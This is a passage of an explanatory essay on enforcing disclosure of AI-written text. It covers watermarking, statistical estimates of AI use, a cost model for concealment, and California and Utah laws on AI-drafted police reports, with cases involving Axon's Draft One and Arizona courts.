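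Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* agree to mark text as well as images, audio and video. They must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), but many replies to patients are shorter than that. By February 2027, they must also make their watermark detection work together, so that nobody has to try each company's tool in turn. Ordinary recipients may not benefit much, because the code treats watermark detection in free-form text as less reliable and gives only specialists access to it, according to the Portuguese law firm PLMJ.

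Copying a chatbot's reply into an email loses any metadata but keeps any watermark in the wording. Changing a few words weakens the watermark slightly, and thorough rewriting can remove it. Losing the watermark is reasonable when the signer does the rewriting, since much of the wording is then hers, but humanizer software can also remove it without any work from her. A watermark in a long letter would be strong evidence that the wording came from an AI system. Not finding one shows very little, because the letter may be too short or may come from a system that doesn't add watermarks. Neither result shows whether the signer read the letter before sending it.

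### One sermon or thousands

The diocese that tested 1,000 sermons got 106 flags and can't tell which nine are false. It can still estimate what share of the sermons AI drafted if it knows the detector's error rates. It subtracts the 1% false positive rate from the 10.6% of sermons flagged, then divides the resulting 9.6 points by the 96-point gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate. The result is 10%, which is the true share.

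Word-frequency methods estimate AI's share of a collection of documents without classifying any single one. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes how Liang and colleagues estimated this share for United Nations press releases. Researchers collect human texts from before ChatGPT and have AI write texts of the same kind from the same instructions. They measure how often each word appears in the two sets, then find the mixture of human and AI text that best matches the new documents.

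Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI sentences and 2% of the sentences in this year's sermons. The best estimate from that word alone is that AI wrote a quarter of the sermon sentences, because a mixture of three-quarters human and one-quarter AI sentences gives 2%. Real estimates combine many words, and the researchers check the method on mixtures whose proportions they already know.

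Word frequencies can reveal AI use in large collections of text because individual habits mostly cancel out. According to *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025), the frequency of "delve" in a large index of research rose from 0.056% in 2022 to 0.793% in 2024. One author may simply like the word, but personal taste can't explain a fourteenfold rise in two years.

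The estimates depend heavily on the texts used for comparison. If researchers compared sermons with newspaper articles, they could mistake the ordinary vocabulary of sermons for signs of AI. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) examines this problem in research papers. It estimates AI use for each country and field twice, first against a pooled set of comparison texts and then against texts from the same group. It also tests the method on papers from 2021, for which the estimate should be close to zero.

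Changes over time are easier to trust than a single year's figure, because a detector with fixed settings should make similar errors each year. Suvanto and colleagues found at least one flagged paragraph in 2.4% of British statements in 2021 and 15.5% in early 2026. In Sweden, they found that the share of motions flagged as a whole rose from 0.03% in the 2021–22 session to 6.5% in 2025–26. They also searched the texts for chatbot names and related terms, and found no disclosures of AI use.

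A bishop could use a similar survey to learn that AI drafts about a tenth of the sermons in the diocese, and write guidance without accusing anyone. To find out whether AI drafted a particular sermon, he would have to ask the preacher and look at any earlier drafts she had kept.

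## How can a duty to disclose be enforced?

If a bishop asks a preacher whether AI wrote her sermon, she may have no drafts to show him, and she may lose some of his trust by saying yes. Most people who sign AI-written text are never asked. A rule that relies on them to disclose it voluntarily has to account for the trust they may lose by doing so.

### When silence pays

Let D be the trust that a signer loses by disclosing AI use, E the trust she loses if somebody else exposes it, and p the chance of exposure. Disclosing costs her D for certain. Keeping quiet costs her E with probability p, an expected loss of p × E. Silence therefore pays when:

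p × E < D, or equivalently p < D ÷ E

If disclosure lowers trust by 10 points (D) and exposure lowers it by 15 (E), silence loses less trust on average until the chance of being found out (p) passes 10 ÷ 15, or two thirds. Experiments support the idea that exposure lowers trust more than disclosure does, but the ratio here is only an illustration. Even if exposure lowered trust three times as much as disclosure, silence would lose less on average until p passed one in three.

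The chance of exposure for a single text is probably far below that, because recipients of personal messages rarely suspect AI and humanizer tools defeat many detectors. But the risk builds up for regular users. If each sermon carries an independent 2% chance of exposure, a preacher who doesn't disclose her use of AI in 55 sermons has a 67% chance of being exposed at least once. That is just above the break-even point, provided her congregation's trust falls only once, whether she tells them or somebody else does. A preacher who decides one sermon at a time may never calculate this cumulative risk.

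The formula leaves out a good deal. Many people would feel dishonest if they kept quiet, even if nobody found out. A fine or a dismissal would make exposure worse for the signer. The signer's calculation doesn't include harm to colleagues, who may come under suspicion too.

An institution can raise p by keeping records, raise E by punishing concealment, or lower D by making disclosure routine. Police forces have gone furthest in keeping records.

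### California's law on police reports

Prosecutors use police reports to decide whether to charge a suspect, and judges use them to decide whether to hold one. Some officers now use software that drafts the report from body-camera recordings. California's Senate Bill 524 (SB 524) has regulated those reports since 1 January 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in its entry *California SB 524*.

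The report must name every AI program used and state prominently, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." Earlier versions of the bill required this disclosure on each page. The final text allows it either on each page or in the body of the report, though some departments still plan to put it on every page, which is safer because pages get separated.

The officer must also sign to verify that she has reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct. California already makes it a crime for an officer to knowingly file a false report, so the signature makes it harder to blame the software for a falsehood. It does less to prevent carelessness, because an officer who skims a draft and misses an error hasn't knowingly filed a false report.

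The department must keep the first draft, meaning the text that AI produced on its own, for as long as it keeps the report. This is probably the law's most useful provision, because anyone who has the draft can compare it with the signed version. The phrase "fully or in part" doesn't show how much AI wrote, since it covers both a report written entirely by AI and one with a single AI paragraph. The draft doesn't count as the officer's statement, presumably so that nobody can treat a sentence she deleted as something she once claimed.

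Finally, the department must keep an audit trail, a record of how the report was produced. The trail must identify at least the person who used AI and any footage the software worked from.

SB 524 specifies no penalty. It also covers only software that drafts from camera recordings or from an officer's dictation, as *SB 524*, by the law firm AW Attorneys, explains. It probably doesn't cover an officer who types her notes into an ordinary chatbot.

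Most bills on AI labelling put the duty to disclose on the person using the tool, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026), a review of such bills. California instead requires police departments to adopt a disclosure policy and keep the records. That seems wise, because the officer has the most to gain from not disclosing and could fail to save a draft.

### A drafting tool that kept no drafts

Draft One, a tool from the American company Axon, uses a version of ChatGPT to write the narrative of a police report from an officer's body camera audio. The officer corrects it, fills in the gaps and signs an acknowledgement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, investigated the tool and found that the draft disappeared as soon as the officer closed the window. EFF (2025) quotes an Axon product manager who said this was deliberate, because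 "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. He apparently meant the duty to hand over evidence in court.

Another Axon executive argued that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every draft. EFF replied that a Draft One report has two authors, Axon's software and the officer. The reply is persuasive because comparing the AI draft with the final report shows which words came from the officer, whereas an old word-processor draft only shows how one person's wording changed.

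Draft One logged that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not which words the software had supplied. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't even list the reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it required a disclosure in each one and could search for the words "Draft One".

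Axon changed Draft One after California acted. Its *Draft One User Guide* announced a setting, due in December 2025, that stores the original AI draft. The setting is off by default, and Axon doesn't save the versions between that draft and the signed report. With the setting on, comparing the two should be enough to show what changed.

The guide also describes how a department can push officers to read what they sign. The software can insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of squirrels, and block the report until the officer removes them. It can also require the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words, but moving words around counts as a change, so an officer can meet the target without checking any facts. In one version of the product, an officer can copy up to half of a draft in small pieces before having to sign the acknowledgement. Officers can also delete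 the automatic disclosure. The log still records that they used the tool, so a supervisor who compared the log with the report would catch the deletion, but supervisors may not make that comparison.

### Have police departments complied?

Police organisations opposed the bill, and their lobbying narrowed it. An early version required departments to keep every draft, not just the first, according to a history of the bill's versions published by CalMatters, a Californian news site. The president of the Peace Officers Research Association of California, which lobbies for police unions, said this would have put a "significant administrative burden" on short-staffed forces, according to KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025).

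The concession probably did little harm, since the first draft is enough to answer the main question. Police departments don't seem to find the final law very burdensome. In October 2025 a spokesman for the Fresno police told KVPR that Draft One already produced the disclosure, the signatures and the audit trail. Fresno still had to store the first draft and put the disclosure on every page instead of only the first.

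The law also requires departments that don't use AI to have a policy. The San Diego Police Department complied the day before the law took effect by issuing an order, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), that states the requirements and authorises no AI program for reports. The new rules evidently didn't deter the department from considering one, because by July 2026 it was asking companies about such a program. McWhinney (2026), in *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*, reported an estimated contract value of between $500,000 and $3 million.

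Nobody seems to have published an audit of whether police officers in California label their reports, and outsiders would struggle to conduct one because, as EFF points out, the state exempts police narratives from public-records requests. Defence lawyers can see the reports in their own cases, so they are the most likely to notice a missing draft. Because the law sets no penalty, they have to persuade a judge that the omission matters.

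Utah passed its law first. The table compares it with California's, using the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and AGORA's *Utah S.B. 180*.

| | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 7 May 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Label | Disclaimer that the report contains AI content | Statement of AI use, with the name of each program |
| Signer's promise | Certifies the report's accuracy | Verifies that she reviewed the report and that the facts are true |
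| First AI draft | No requirement | Department keeps it as long as the report |
| Audit trail | No requirement | Identifies the user and any footage |
| Penalty | Department's policy must warn of discipline | None named |

Utah's law threatens discipline but doesn't require the records that would show who should be disciplined, while California's requires those records but leaves any punishment to others. A law that required records and also provided for discipline would be better than either.

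### Who can punish concealment?

Sanctions can't easily replace records. If F is a penalty on top of the lost trust, disclosure becomes the better choice once p × (E + F) reaches D, so F has to be at least D ÷ p − E. With D at 10 and E at 15, a penalty worth 5 points is enough if half of all concealment comes to light. If only a tenth does, the penalty has to be worth 85 points. Few employers would impose a penalty that severe for an unlabelled letter, and it would be unjust to the few people they caught.

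Doctors who break AB 3030, California's law on AI messages to patients, fall under the jurisdiction of the medical board, and hospitals under that of the state's licensing authorities. But a doctor who has read a message needn't label it, so the board would have to prove that nobody read it. A therapist who breaks Illinois's 2025 law on AI in therapy faces a fine of up to $10,000 per violation. No penalty imposed under either law seems to have become widely known.

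Courts have punished people mainly for false content. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge wrote that matters would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem when their opponents first questioned the cases. His approach is a good model for employers because it reserves the heaviest penalty for covering up and so gives people a reason to confess.

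Employers can warn or dismiss staff, but the examples so far aren't encouraging. The Vanderbilt email disclosed that ChatGPT had been used, and two deans had to step back. Karsten Wildberger's ministry told the newspapers nothing and faced milder consequences. The cases differ in other ways, but a cautious employee could conclude from them that saying nothing is safer.

Voters can punish a politician only if they learn what she did, and they judge her on everything else too. Churches differ in who can discipline clergy. A Catholic bishop can restrict a priest's right to preach, while a Baptist congregation hires and dismisses its own pastor. Ed Litton, whose borrowed sermons caused a scandal among Southern Baptists, served out his one-year term as the denomination's president but didn't seek the customary second one, saying he wanted to work on racial reconciliation.

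An easier way to raise E is to ask authors directly. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) audited about 250,000 articles, and a detector flagged roughly 9% of the recent ones as wholly or partly AI-generated. Rates were high among guest opinion pieces at leading papers, so the study recommends that editors collect a statement about AI use with each submission. An author who used AI and says nothing can tell herself that nobody asked, but if she ticks "no AI" she has lied, which weighs more on her conscience and does more harm to her reputation if it comes out. Asking doesn't make discovery more likely, though. The question also has to be precise, because the medical ghostwriters' clients could often answer the journals' loosely worded forms truthfully without disclosing the ghostwriting.

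### Making disclosure routine

Reducing the damage that disclosure does to a person's reputation may be the most humane option, because it doesn't depend on catching anybody. If every doctor in a hospital sends AI drafts with the same notice, as at UC San Diego Health, patients have no reason to think worse of a doctor who discloses AI use. When software adds the notice automatically, a doctor who wants to hide AI use has to remove it, which is harder to excuse than forgetting to add one.

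Two recent cases in Arizona show how fragile the arrangement is. On 29 October 2026 a state trooper arrested a man for drink-driving on an interstate in Phoenix. The trooper's report described a speed of 100 miles per hour, a smell of alcohol and failed sobriety tests. It ended with a note that the AI tool Truleo had assisted and that the content reflected the officer's own observations. Daniel Fenzel, a county court commissioner, said he couldn't find probable cause, the legal ground for holding a suspect, because he couldn't tell whether AI had written the allegations. He released the man but left open whether the case could go ahead (ABC News, *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report*, 2026). The man then missed his next court date (Henderson, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, 2026).

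The trooper was worse off for being open, since a colleague who deleted the note would probably have kept his suspect in custody. But Fenzel objected that he couldn't tell from the note what AI had contributed, and a saved first draft could have shown this. Records can therefore lower D as well as raise p, because they let an honest signer prove how much of the work was hers.

In the second case, police in the town of Gilbert arrested a woman after a domestic dispute and disclosed that they had used Draft One. Fenzel found no probable cause for the most serious charge, but mainly because, according to the narrative, she had made no specific threats and hadn't moved towards the alleged victim. He accepted the lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight because he knew so little about AI's part in the report.

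Prosecutors at the Maricopa County Attorney's Office had already reacted to the first case by emailing police agencies, as Grigg (2026) reported in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) describes the office's suggested wording. Officers would declare that they used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" for matters such as grammar and organisation, and that all the facts came from their own investigation.

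That might be true of an officer who had a chatbot tidy her prose, but it would be misleading on a report that Draft One composed from a recording. The office admitted it didn't know exactly what judges wanted, and it chose words likely to reassure them. The main danger of routine disclosure is that someone writes a standard sentence to satisfy whoever objects, everybody pastes it in, and it becomes as uninformative as "editorial assistance" was in the hormone articles.

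Prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, took the opposite approach in September 2024. They were the first in the United States to announce publicly that they wouldn't accept police narratives written with AI help, according to Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025). Their worry about accuracy is reasonable. But for an officer who has used AI anyway, this refusal makes D as large as it can be, because she loses the whole report if she discloses it. Such a ban needs good records to work, and the tool she used may not keep any.

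### What hospitals, schools and churches could copy

The duty is easiest to enforce in hospitals, because they already provide the software, and it can log what a doctor did with each draft. The telemedicine service that counted the messages sent unchanged must have kept a log like this. A hospital could have a senior clinician compare a small sample of drafts with what patients received. That would also show whether doctors were reading the drafts, which a label alone can't show.

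Most schools lack a single drafting tool, but ordinary word processors can store earlier versions of a document, and some teachers already ask students for these versions. A school could ask staff to keep their notes and first drafts of references and report comments until the complaints period ends. It would need to look at them only if a parent asked.

Most churches have no regulator, and a small congregation won't audit its minister, so enforcement depends on its denomination, board and customs. A board could agree with the minister on which uses of AI she will mention, and ask her about them at the yearly review. The board would still have hardly any power to detect a lie, but the minister could no longer use the excuse that nobody had told her what to disclose. The agreement would also give a minister who does disclose some protection against members who think she shouldn't have used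 AI at all.

### What the records cost

Keeping records takes time, and AI tools may not save enough of it to make up for this. *SB 524 (Arreguín)* (2025), a July 2025 document from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, noted that the only randomised trial of AI police reports had found no measurable saving in writing time. The main expense is having somebody read the drafts, since storing them automatically costs almost nothing.

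A record of who wrote a text can also reveal a good deal about the writer. Draft One's log includes the officer's name, her computer's network address and the recordings she used. A school with similar logs could see which teachers wrote their reports at midnight or took twice as long as their colleagues. Teachers would have good reason to want a written promise that managers will open the logs only after a complaint.

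Recipients' privacy matters more. The committee's analysis recounts a health worker's testimony that an AI system described a patient with HIV as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the garden. A doctor who catches that error deletes it, but if the hospital keeps every first draft, the false statement stays in a file that a hacker or a lawyer might reach years later. Some drafts in Axon's system stay there indefinitely because a draft that isn't linked to a particular recording can't be deleted.

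Retained drafts could also make doctors more timid. If a draft advised a patient to go to hospital and the doctor sensibly removed that advice, the deletion would look damning in a lawsuit if things went badly. To avoid that risk, doctors might leave in advice they think unnecessary.

For pastoral letters, the risks of keeping drafts probably outweigh the benefits. A chatbot's draft of a letter to a bereaved or divorcing parishioner may contain things the parishioner told the minister in confidence, and the need to prove who chose the words doesn't justify storing it in a church office. The minister could instead record only that she used AI.

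Strict record-keeping also pushes people towards tools that keep no records. A teacher who dislikes the school's logged system can open a chatbot on her own phone, as teachers did at the college in Punjab that banned ChatGPT. The school then has no record of the text, and a child's details have gone to a company it has no agreement with. A hospital or school that wants honest records therefore has to make the approved tool at least as convenient as the private one, and avoid punishing people for anything in the log that they have disclosed.
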